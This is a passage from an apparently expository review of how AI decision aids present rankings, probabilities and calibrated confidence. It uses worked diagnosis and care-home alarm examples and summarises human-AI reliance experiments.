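Small gaps can also reverse when the model is retrained. Suppose that retraining on a new sample of patients typically moves each probability by about five points in either direction, independently of the others. B would then come out ahead of A about a quarter of the time, while C would almost never overtake B. *The marginal majority effect*, a study of how popularity influences choice, describes sudden jumps in how often people choose an option when it overtakes another in a ranking. If doctors react to ranks in this way, a trivial change in the model could lead many of them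 to choose B instead of A.

Ranks also make it harder for users to add what they know. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) analyses a similar problem in job markets. In its model, an employer sees an error-prone ranking of candidates and whether each candidate is busy. Busy candidates tend to be better but have less time to offer, so the employer has to weigh this information against the ranking.

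A doctor who notices something the model didn't take into account has to do much the same. A finding that doubles the odds of B relative to A should put B first, because the two were almost equally likely. An equally strong finding in favour of C should not put C first, because A was about five times as likely as C. The doctor can't tell from the ranks alone which situation applies.

The length of a list affects how people interpret a rank. *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations* (Barnea, 2026) found that participants preferred to hire someone ranked 3rd of 12 over someone ranked 6th of 24, although both were a quarter of the way down their lists. Barnea proposes that people judge a rank mainly by its distance from the top. The eight experiments had more than 4,400 participants, according to Bocconi University. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* describes ten other experiments,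 which found that the differences between ranked items seemed smaller on longer lists. Adding unlikely diagnoses to the bottom of a list might therefore make A and C look closer together without changing their probabilities.

### Ranks that add no information

In *The Power of Rank Information*, Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick tested whether ranks influence people who already have the ratings those ranks are based on. They analysed 70 years of basketball records and ran six experiments with more than 3,600 online participants. The American Psychological Association summarised the paper in *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021).

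In one experiment, participants chose among six restaurants. One group saw ratings out of five for food, service and overall quality, another saw only a ranking, and a third saw both. The ranking listed the restaurants in order of overall rating, and all the participants knew this. Of the people who saw only the ratings, 30% chose the restaurant with the highest overall rating, compared with 42% of those who saw both.

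The effect also appeared when participants made a hiring decision or chose a gym or a drain cleaner. It persisted when the options were numbered from 3 to 8, so the top option benefited even when it wasn't labeled number one. If the same is true of medical advice, hiding a model's first choice may just lead people to favor its second.

The basketball records support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Sports journalists vote each year for the all-NBA team, a selection of the league's best players. They were more likely to choose a player who had ranked first in points, assists or rebounds than one with a similar overall record but no first place. The journalists may have responded to the rank itself, or they may have valued players who were outstanding at one thing.

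Chun and Larrick think the main cause is attention. In a 2026 interview on *Choiceology*, a podcast from Charles Schwab, Larrick said people remembered the details of the top-ranked option best. When the ranks applied only to the overall ratings, people were poor at recalling which restaurant had the best food. He considers the effect irrational because the ranking gave them no new information.

Another possible explanation is that some participants took the ranking as a hint that the overall rating was the one that mattered. Larrick said that ranks drew people to the top option on whichever rating was ranked, which fits both explanations. The memory results favour the attention explanation, but people may also look longer at an option because they already plan to choose it.

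Other experiments show that attention can affect choice directly. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of research on decisions and the brain, reports that people were 6% to 11% more likely to choose a food or art item after seeing it for 900 milliseconds instead of 300. Preference also affects attention. *Salience effects in information acquisition* found in three experiments that people looked up more information about whichever option was already ahead. A ranking could therefore start a cycle in which the top option gets more attention, looks better as a result, and then gets even more attention.

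Designers may be able to weaken this cycle. *Who's on first*, a set of 12 studies with 4,496 participants, found that people paid more attention to higher-ranked competitors and remembered them better. The difference shrank when something shifted their attention to the lower ranks. On a diagnosis list, a note beside D that it can be fatal might have the same effect, although the studies concerned rankings of people, not medical options.

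### Evidence about order alone

Position can influence people even without rank numbers. In search results, this influence is hard to separate from the quality of the ranking, because the first result is often the most relevant. Random order avoids this problem because position is then unrelated to quality. The American public radio station WUWM (2015) reported on a list of economics papers in which the first paper was chosen at random. Economists clicked on and downloaded that paper far more than those further down.

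This finding probably applies to which diagnosis a doctor reads first, and to the risk that a hurried doctor won't reach the bottom of a long list. The effect is less likely to be the same size, because downloading a paper takes almost no effort and doesn't stop an economist from downloading another. A doctor usually has to settle on one treatment plan, knows the patient, and can take in four diagnoses at a glance.

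Few experiments have varied only the order of the options in AI or clinical advice. Neither the sepsis experiment nor the Japanese trial of a ten-item diagnosis list did so. Riches and colleagues calculated a success rate for diagnosis software, but a program scores the same whether the right diagnosis is first or last on its list.

*Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* reports that clinicians' changes of diagnosis depended partly on whether the correct one was among the top ten displayed. But the program was more likely to display the correct diagnosis prominently for clinicians who had already thought of it, presumably because they entered more relevant findings. The study therefore can't show how much the prominent position itself helped.

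In a direct test of ranking, doctors would see the same four diagnoses in order of probability, in alphabetical order, in random order or in tiers, with everything else on the screen identical. Researchers would need to report accuracy separately for cases where the top diagnosis was right and cases where it was wrong. They would also need to tell doctors how the list was sorted, because doctors may assume that any list from a computer starts with the best option.

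### Alternatives to a plain ranking

The simplest change is to name the criterion, with a heading such as "most likely first". A doctor worried about dangerous diseases would then know to read further down. People would probably still tend to favor the top entry, however, since participants in the restaurant experiment did so even though they knew exactly where the ranking came from.

A ranking criterion can also be worse than it sounds. Some systems might sort treatments by how often doctors choose them, and that order then affects what doctors choose. *The marginal majority effect* cites mathematical work on systems in which choices depend only on popularity rank. Such systems can settle on different favourites, and are likely to settle on one that isn't the best.

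Because the gap between A and B is small, the list could mark them as a near-tie, either by giving both first place or by printing "too close to separate" beside them. The designer has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie, ideally by checking how often the lower-ranked of two options with that gap turns out to be right. This check is especially important for programs like the Japanese one, whose scores are not probabilities.

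Tiers take this further by sorting all the options into a few groups, such as likely and unlikely. But near-ties don't always form neat groups. The third, fourth and fifth diseases on the Japanese program's list scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.77. If a gap of less than 0.12 counts as a tie, the third disease ties with the fourth and the fourth with the fifth, but the third doesn't tie with the fifth. Any grouping of these three will therefore either separate two diseases that tie or put together two that don't.

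Grouping options into tiers also affects what people choose. Bryan, Hoffman and Sariri, in *Information Frictions and Employee Sorting between Startups*, ran a job board for 26 young companies and randomly chose which applicants saw experts' coarse ratings of the companies. The ratings shifted applications strongly towards the higher-rated companies. The *Choiceology* episode describes a similar shift after the research firm Morningstar began rating investment funds from one to five globes for sustainability. Over the next 11 months, investors put about $24 billion more into five-globe funds than they took out, and withdrew more than $12 billion from one-globe funds. In both cases, though, the ratings gave people new information, so a strong response may have been reasonable.

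Tiers based only on probability would leave D in the bottom group. A separate group for diagnoses too dangerous to miss would fix that, but deciding which diagnoses belong there would again require judging harm.

Letting users re-sort the list shows them how much the order depends on the criterion. A doctor who switched from probability to expected harm would see A fall from first place to third and might reconsider choosing it. But many users ignore optional features, as most participants in the face-matching experiments ignored the hidden similarity score. Most doctors might never change the order, so the designer still has to choose a good default.

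Random order gives no diagnosis a lasting advantage, but one still comes first for each patient, and one time in four it would be D. Alphabetical order is easier to search but favours some diagnoses for no medical reason. On the Japanese program's list, it would put diseases beginning with "Acute" in the top three places and move polyneuropathy from second place to seventh.

### The case for ranking

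Both orders also discard useful information. A model that has compared a patient with thousands of others has some basis for putting A ahead of D, and a doctor who doesn't see that order has to work it out again. Larrick describes following ranks as efficient but incomplete. That efficiency matters most when time is short or the options are hard to compare.

*Impact of uncertainty visualizations on multi-criteria decision-making* (Newendorp, 2024) provides some indirect support. Participants made 12 decisions about products using bar charts of four criteria and the importance of each. Adding a recommendation improved accuracy when the charts showed a range of uncertainty, but made no significant difference when they showed exact scores. A recommendation is different from a ranking, but both save the user from combining the criteria.

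Suppose the invented doctor from the discussion of option sets, who recognises the right diagnosis half the time, sees all four diagnoses, picks the first one on the list when unsure, and treats only the chosen disease. The table compares the results for three orders, using the harms above and ignoring any harm from unnecessary treatment.

| Order of the list | Right diagnosis | Average harm per patient |
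|---|---|---|
| By probability | 73.0% | 3.2 |
| By expected harm | 70.5% | 1.6 |
| Random | 62.5% | 2.7 |

Ranking by probability produces the highest share of correct diagnoses, about ten percentage points more than random order. Some of that gain would disappear if the ranking made the doctor pay less attention to the options below the top one. The doctor in the example recognises the right diagnosis in half of the cases where it isn't at the top. If ranking reduced that share to below about 31%, random order would produce more correct diagnoses.

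However, ranking by probability leads to more harm than random order, even if the doctor remains just as attentive. It always steers an unsure doctor towards A, the least harmful of the four diseases to miss.

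## Attaching a probability to each option

Printing a probability beside each option in a ranked list shows how far apart the options are, which the ranking alone does not. But a doctor also needs to know what the probabilities refer to and how accurate they are, and the screen usually shows neither.

### What the percentage refers to

In the four-diagnosis example, the 46% beside A should mean that this patient has a 46% chance of having A. Percentages on similar screens can mean other things.

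One probability a system can show is its average accuracy, which is the same for every case and so doesn't help people decide which answers to accept. In the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did as well on these puzzles as it had before, they would have scored about 26 percentage points higher by accepting every answer.

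A percentage may also be the chance of an outcome if the doctor chooses a given option. The sepsis model described earlier estimated the risk of death under each treatment plan. Suppose a very ill patient has a 40% chance of survival with the best plan and a 30% chance with the next best. A doctor who reads 40% as the chance that the plan is right may reject the best treatment. Outcome probabilities also don't have to add up to 100%, because each one is for a different course of action.

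Some systems add the probabilities of several diagnoses together. In earlier work on skin cancer, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) compared a probability for each diagnosis with a single probability that the lesion was malignant. If B and D in the four-diagnosis example were cancers, the single figure would be 45%, even though the most likely diagnosis, A, is harmless. That figure helps a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but not which disease to suspect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites Tschandl and colleagues as evidence that showing confidence improves diagnosis, but comparing two kinds of probability can't show that either is better than none.

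A confidence score may not be a probability. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed an experiment in which people approved or rejected loans with help from a model. The screen showed a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the researchers classed scores below 44.3 as low. When there are two options, the one a model predicts has a probability of at least 50%, so a score of 44 can't be the chance that the prediction is right. The score came from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability across the options. Under the simplest scaling, 44 corresponds to a probability of about 87%, but a participant who read it as a percentage would have thought the prediction was more likely to be wrong than right.

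### Measuring calibration

Even a probability with a clear meaning can be wrong. Suppose a hospital finds 200 past cases in which its program gave the top diagnosis a probability of about 46%. The diagnosis was right in 70 of them, or 35%, so the displayed probability was about 11 percentage points too high. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 42%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

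To summarise calibration across all cases, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort past cases into bands by displayed probability, find the gap between displayed and observed rates in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |observed rate − average displayed probability|

The table adds two more invented bands to the hospital's 200 cases.

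| Displayed probability | Cases | Right | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 200 | 70 | 35% | 11 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 500 | 440 | 88% | 2 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 11 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 2, or 4.7 points. This average is low because half the cases are the easiest ones, on which the program is nearly calibrated. The gap is 11 points in the 46% band, where a doctor is most likely to be undecided.

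A program can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless for telling cases apart. If it is right 70% of the time and displays 70% for every patient, its ECE is zero. A program that correctly displays 90% for half its patients and 50% for the other half also has an ECE of zero, but is far more informative.

The Brier score distinguishes between them. For each case, it takes the displayed probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

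Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The program that always displays 70% scores 0.21, and the more informative one scores 0.17. The Brier score also penalises poor calibration, though sometimes only slightly. The hospital's 200 cases score 0.240 with the displayed 46%, and would have scored 0.228 with the correct 35%. That 0.228 reflects how hard it is to predict an outcome that occurs 35% of the time.

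Neither measure works well for small probabilities unless there are many cases. If the program displayed 4% for diagnosis D in 200 past cases, we would expect about 8 of those patients to have D, but chance could put the number anywhere from 3 to 14, so the hospital could not tell whether the true figure was 2% or 6%.

### Recalibrating the scores

Designers can recalibrate a model without retraining it. They take past cases the model was not trained on, compare its scores with the actual results, and fit a correction. The simplest correction replaces the figure shown for each band of scores with the rate observed in that band, so the program would display 35% instead of 46%.

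A smoother method applies one formula to every score. For a system that gives a single answer with probability *p*, the corrected probability *q* is

log [*q* / (1 − *q*)] = *b* + *w* × log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Changing *b* moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing *w* makes them more or less extreme. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.46, a displayed 46% becomes 35% and a displayed 80% becomes 72%.

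One common method for recalibrating a list of options raises every probability to the same power and then rescales them to add up to 100%. A power below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling the probabilities closer together. With a power of two-thirds, the four diagnoses change from 46%, 41%, 9% and 4% to about 41%, 38%, 14% and 8%. Their order by probability stays the same, but D moves to the top by expected harm because its probability has doubled. With the harms used earlier, ignoring D now carries about 4.0 units of expected harm and ignoring B about 3.8. Calibration can therefore change the order of a list ranked by expected harm, even if the list shows no percentages.

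A calibration correction fitted in one hospital can fail in another where the disease is more or less common. Suppose a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have a certain disease uses a calibrated program that displays 50% for one patient. The patient's findings have quadrupled the odds of disease, from 1:4 to 1:1. In a general practice where 5% of patients have the disease, the same findings would raise the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%, but the program would still display 50% unless someone adjusted it.

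New scanners, treatments or record-keeping habits can also change how scores relate to results. Even at the original hospital, an average can hide differences between groups. If the 200 cases were 100 younger patients with 50 correct diagnoses and 100 older patients with 20, the corrected display of 35% would be too low for the younger group and too high for the older one.

### Experiments with displayed confidence

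In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding probabilities to a ranked list. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Participants first chose from six labels in random order, then saw the same labels ranked by an AI model and could change their answer. About half also saw a probability for each label, shown as a number and a coloured bar.

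People who saw the probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. Average confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups, at 58% and 56% respectively. Because accuracy rose without a matching rise in confidence, the researchers suggest that probabilities may reduce overconfidence. The data probably understate how overconfident both groups were, because the researchers scored each confidence rating at the bottom of its range, counting "80–99%" as 80%.

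The improvement came mainly from plants (53% against 46%), which participants knew less about. For animals, the difference was not significant. Probabilities may have helped simply by leading people to choose the AI's first label more often. That label was right 59% of the time, so choosing it more often would have improved either group's score.

The displayed probabilities were also far too low for one label. The model supplied five labels, and the researchers added a sixth so that the right answer was always available. The sixth label always had a probability below 1%, but it was correct for 5 of the 32 photographs (16%). Anyone who took the probabilities literally would have ruled it out. A diagnosis program can make the same kind of error when a patient has a disease the program doesn't cover.

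The evidence from *Why not both?* (2025) is harder to interpret. Participants first predicted on their own whether a person earned more than $100,000, using eight facts such as age and occupation. (The paper lists 120 participants in its abstract but 112 in its methods section.) One group then saw only a model's prediction, and a second also saw its probability. A third saw the probability and the model's recall for each income category, and a fourth saw all of this with explanations.

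The three groups that saw a probability scored significantly above the model's 75% accuracy, while the group that saw only the prediction did not. But the prediction-only group improved most over its unaided answers. The third and fourth groups were more accurate to begin with and did not improve significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding a probability helped more than giving the prediction alone.

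Accuracy rose mainly when participants were unsure and the model was confident. This also happened in the prediction-only group, whose members couldn't see the model's confidence, so showing the confidence can't be the main reason. People who are unsure tend to take advice, and a confident model is more likely to be right.

Showing the probability did affect how much people said they relied on the model. In the second group, self-rated reliance was 19% higher when the model was confident than when it wasn't. In the third and fourth groups, the model's confidence made almost no difference. The extra figures may have made the probability seem less trustworthy, or participants may have found them confusing.

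Recall is easy to misread. For a model that predicts who is a high earner, recall is the share of actual high earners that the model correctly identifies. The paper defines it this way but then treats it as the share of the model's "high earner" predictions that are correct. The two can differ widely. If there are 20 high earners, and the model labels 30 people as high earners, including 16 of those 20, its recall is 80%, but only 53% of its "high earner" predictions are correct.

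*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested displayed confidence in a diabetes meal-planning task. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time with one of six kinds of support. By the published counts, participants needed this support because they were no more likely to give way to good advice than to bad. They corrected 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and changed 46% of their right answers to wrong ones when the AI was wrong.

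The 18 people who then saw the AI's confidence became significantly more accurate (*p* = 0.004), but their ratings of trust in the AI did not change significantly. They also saw an estimate of their own performance, and comparing the two may have helped as much as the AI's figure did. The group was small, and the paper contradicts itself about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy, so this is weak evidence that displaying the AI's confidence alone improves accuracy.

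There is clearer evidence that people respond to the level of confidence they see. In Cau and Spano's reanalysis, which combined the loan experiment with one on job applications, 242 people made decisions with help from a model. When the model was right, the odds of a correct human decision were 2.8 times as high if it displayed high confidence rather than low. Part of the difference may come from the cases, because those in which the model displayed high confidence may also be easier for people.

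Such responsiveness doesn't guarantee better judgement. Another paper by Cau and Spano, *Beyond Awareness* (2025), cites several experiments in which displaying confidence did not improve decisions. In their own experiment with 159 people, participants who answered first and then saw a model's prediction and confidence were more accurate than people without AI. They attribute the improvement to excessive agreement with the model, whose confidence participants also tended to copy.

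### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied misleading confidence with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time. In eight puzzles, right advice had high confidence or wrong advice had low confidence, which the researchers called calibrated. In seven, right advice had low confidence or wrong advice had high confidence. The other five had medium confidence.

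Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence attached to the advice was calibrated, and by 2 points where it was miscalibrated. People were more likely to abandon a correct answer when wrong advice came with high confidence. When correct advice came with low confidence, they kept their own wrong answer more often than they accepted the correction.

This use of "calibrated" differs from the usual one, which applies to a set of cases rather than to one answer. In the usual sense, a calibrated AI is wrong in one out of five cases where it displays 80%, but Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their results show what happens when the displayed confidence guides users towards or away from the correct answer in a particular case. Even a perfectly calibrated system will sometimes mislead its users this way.

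Under the paper's definition, wrong advice counted as calibrated only if its confidence was low, so two of the findings about overreliance are the same finding. The measure of automation bias is 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice, and 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice. People followed wrong advice more readily when it was labelled as confident, whether or not they had any sense of how accurate the labels were.

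Participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful on calibrated puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the mismatch on the other puzzles. That is possible, but everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could also explain such a small gap.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of ordinary miscalibration. In the first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs, choosing from three options before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

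| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 28.6% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26.2% |

A ten-point error in either direction removed more than a third of the advice's benefit. The error in the hospital example was about that large, so a gap that looks modest in an audit can matter in use. Most participants thought the miscalibrated AI's confidence was appropriate and trusted it about as much as the calibrated one.

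In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people before the main task whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. They also gave feedback after each practice question and summarised the AI's performance at the end of the practice. About three-quarters of participants now recognised the miscalibration, and those with the overconfident AI accepted bad advice less often. But they also rejected good advice more often, and overall results did not improve significantly.

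The warning seems to have made people doubt the AI's answers as well as its percentages. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. Someone who learns that an AI displaying 80% is right only 70% of the time should subtract about ten percentage points and keep using it, but many participants apparently concluded that it was a poor adviser.

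People can learn to make the right correction under easier conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch moving dots and then judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's displayed confidence was the only useful clue. Participants found out after each of 50 trials whether they had judged the AI correctly.

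| How the AI displayed confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with an overconfident AI learned to require a higher confidence figure before believing it. Learning was much harder when confidence was reversed, so that higher figures meant lower accuracy. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of participants in that group as non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. People started out expecting high confidence to mean high accuracy, and many never gave up that expectation.

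The standard AI was not well calibrated either. The published settings imply that when it displayed 60%, it was right about 96% of the time. Participants succeeded because its confidence was almost always higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and they could learn which confidence level best separated the two. Someone who knew this pattern perfectly would have judged 97% of cases correctly. Few real systems separate right and wrong answers so cleanly, and a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

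These results help explain why the warnings used by Li, Yang and colleagues had disappointing effects. The people watching dots had no opinion of their own to prefer when they learned that the AI was overconfident. People identifying cities had their own opinions, but rejecting the AI's suggestion helped only if their own choice was better, so they had to judge more than whether the AI was right.

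Some researchers have argued for displaying inaccurate confidence on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could work when people give good advice too little weight. In medicine, exaggerating confidence is risky because it also makes the AI's mistakes more persuasive, and a doctor who discovers the exaggeration may stop believing any of the AI's figures.

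### Language models that state their own confidence

An image classification model calculates a score for every option. A language model can instead write a figure, such as "I am 90% sure", the same way it writes the rest of its answer. This figure may not match the probabilities inside the model or how often its answers are right. Li, Yang and colleagues note that language models can state their confidence in words when prompted, and that some have given wrong answers with high confidence. Li and Steyvers, citing earlier research, describe language models as particularly prone to overconfidence.

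Designers can also derive a figure from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, though these partly reflect how many ways there are to phrase that answer. Or they can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. If it names pneumonia in seven out of ten attempts, the agreement is 70%. But a model may repeat the same mistake every time, so designers also need to check this figure against real cases.

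A third approach uses other models to rate each answer, as in the trial of ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations described earlier. The trial's results are encouraging for this approach, but they are not evidence that a model's statements about itself are reliable.

It is less clear how people use the confidence that language models report. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect of confidence changed substantially with the quality of the AI's explanation. Language models usually present a confidence figure alongside fluent reasoning, so users may judge the reasoning and pay little attention to the figure.

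The AI's certainty may still affect how sure people feel. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The difference was only about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and it appeared whether participants received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation.

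### Choosing which cases to check

A probability is most useful when it helps people decide where to spend their effort. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, and a doctor has time to check a quarter of all cases. The final answer is right in 70% of the cases the doctor checks. The first two displays in the table are perfectly calibrated, while the third is overconfident about the hard cases.

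| Display | Cases the doctor checks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every case | A random quarter | 78% |
| 95% for three-quarters, 35% for the rest | Those at 35% | 89% |
| 95% for three-quarters, 75% for the rest | Those below 50% (none) | 80% |

With the first display, checking lowers accuracy because the doctor replaces answers that are right 80% of the time with answers that are right 70% of the time. With the second, the doctor spends the same effort on the cases where the system is usually wrong. The third separates the cases just as well, but its probabilities are too high, so a doctor who checks only cases below 50% never checks any. A doctor who checked the lowest quarter would still get 89% of cases right.

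A probability helps when it separates cases the system is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong, and when it is calibrated well enough for users to know which probabilities are too low to rely on. Calibration matters less when a designer can use past cases to set that threshold in advance than when each user has to choose it.

The person also has to be good at the cases the system often gets wrong. If the doctor in the example were right in only 35% of them, checking would gain nothing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that used an AI's confidence to decide which questions to pass to people. The AI was right on 46 of the 122 low-confidence questions, or 38%, so its confidence did identify questions that needed another opinion.

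Showing people the AI's top two answers to those questions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The researchers interpret this imbalance as overreliance. The imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. If a doctor's task is to check a doubtful case independently, it may be better to flag the case without showing the AI's suggestion.

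People who see a probability must also compare it with their own chance of being right. A doctor who is right in 60% of cases but believes they are right in 80% will overrule a system that correctly displays 70%. In the first of two studies in *Beyond Awareness*, 128 people predicted incomes without AI and rated their confidence. Cau and Spano classed 90.6% of them as overconfident. Telling people whether they were overconfident did not, by itself, make their later unaided decisions more accurate or their confidence better calibrated.

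## Writing uncertainty as numbers, words, colours or graded alarms

A system can display a probability as a percentage, a count of past cases, a word, a colour or an alarm. People can take in a colour or an alarm faster than a number, but they learn less from it.

Suppose a care home has a system that uses sensors to check each resident's room throughout the night and sends staff a care alert when a resident may need help. Residents need help in 2% of checks. The system sends an alert in 90% of those checks (its sensitivity) and sends none in 95% of the others (its specificity).

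### Why most alarms can be false

In 1,000 checks, a resident needs help 20 times, and the system sends an alert for 18 of them. In the other 980 checks, it sends 49 false alerts. Staff therefore receive 67 alerts, of which 18, or about 27%, are true. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of checks in which someone needs help),

share of alarms that are true = (*b* × sensitivity) / [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)]

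Alerts from the same sensors would be true much more often in a home where residents needed help in 20% of checks. There would be 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, so about 82% would be true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that when the event is rare, most alerts are false even if the alarm is technically good. The absence of an alert is then very reliable. In the first home, the system is silent in 933 checks and misses someone in only two of them.

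### Five ways to show 27%

| Format | On the screen | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 27% | Exact and easy to compare | What the figure refers to |
| Natural frequency | 18 of 67 alerts like this were true | The cases behind the figure | Speed, and easy comparison between counts with different totals |
| Word | "Possible" | Quick to read, no false precision | Whether it means 10% or 50% |
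| Colour | Yellow | Visible at a glance | Position within the band |
| Alarm level | A soft tone and "Check soon" | Attracts attention and suggests a response | The probability, and the reason for the cut-off |

A percentage is the most compact exact format, but people can confuse one percentage with another, as in the earlier example of recall.

Natural frequencies make this mistake less likely. They are counts of cases as they occur, such as 18 true alerts and 49 false ones in 1,000 checks. "27 of 100" is easier for some people to picture than 27%, but it leaves out the counts that show why the figure is so low.

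Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students problems like the care-home calculation. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as natural frequencies. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) also found a clear benefit from natural frequencies, but people solved fewer problems on average, about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

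These experiments tested whether people could work out the probability themselves. A decision aid can do that calculation, which leaves the question of whether people use "27 of 100" better than "27%". The evidence on this is inconclusive, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026).

People interpret probability words less consistently than numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "unlikely" as at most 33%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that members of the public in 24 countries interpreted such terms in the panel's statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning and made the terms easier to tell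 apart.

Under the IPCC's definition, the care-home alert would describe a 27% chance that the resident needs help as "unlikely". That is accurate, but it sounds like a reason to stay in the office, even though a 27% chance that someone is lying on the floor is a good reason to go and look. "Possible" would encourage staff to check, but it could describe almost any probability. Adding the number, as in "possible (27%)", avoids some of the ambiguity.

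### Turning a score into a colour

A colour display needs cut-offs, and these can separate options that are nearly equal. In the four-diagnosis example, a cut-off at 45% would give A (46%) and B (41%) different colours, although they are only five points apart, and would give B the same colour as C (9%), which is 32 points lower. A small change in the model could also move A below the cut-off and make it look as though the patient's condition had changed.

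Markus and colleagues compared colours with numbers in an online experiment. The 104 participants played customer-service staff at a company selling Wi-Fi adapters and matched ten emails to prepared replies. For each email, an AI ranked eight possible replies. One group of 53 saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other 51 saw a green, yellow or red light. The researchers told everyone that the top-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

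Overall accuracy was almost the same. Adding up the published counts gives 92.5% correct with decimals and 91.0% with lights. But the groups differed on three emails.

| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Their lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Not given | Not given | 96% | 80% |
| VI | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| IX | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

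Markus and colleagues discuss emails VI and IX as the ones where the AI's first choice was wrong. In email VI, the right reply had a red light, which may have put people off. In email IX, both replies had yellow lights, so the colours gave people no reason to prefer the wrong one, whereas the decimals favoured it. Hiding the difference helped only because the AI's first choice was wrong, and would have hidden useful information if that choice had been right.

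This explanation is plausible but uncertain. In one place the paper names IV and IX as the emails with AI errors, but in another it discusses VI and IX, and the researchers could not explain the result for IV. The emails also differed in difficulty. The paper mentions no correction for testing several emails at once, and none of the three differences would be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

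The lights did not make the work feel easier. Participants rated their task load at 31.9 out of 100 with lights and 27.3 with decimals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Markus and colleagues suggest that when two options have the same light, the user has to choose between them, whereas decimals always show one option ahead.

The same colour can also have opposite meanings in different systems. In the customer-service experiment, red marked an unsuitable reply, but on an alarm panel it usually marks the most serious warning. People who use both kinds of display need labels as well as colours.

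For an alarm, a designer can choose the cut-off by comparing the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of a needless visit and *M* the cost of missing someone who needs help. If the probability that the resident needs help is *p*, an alert is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

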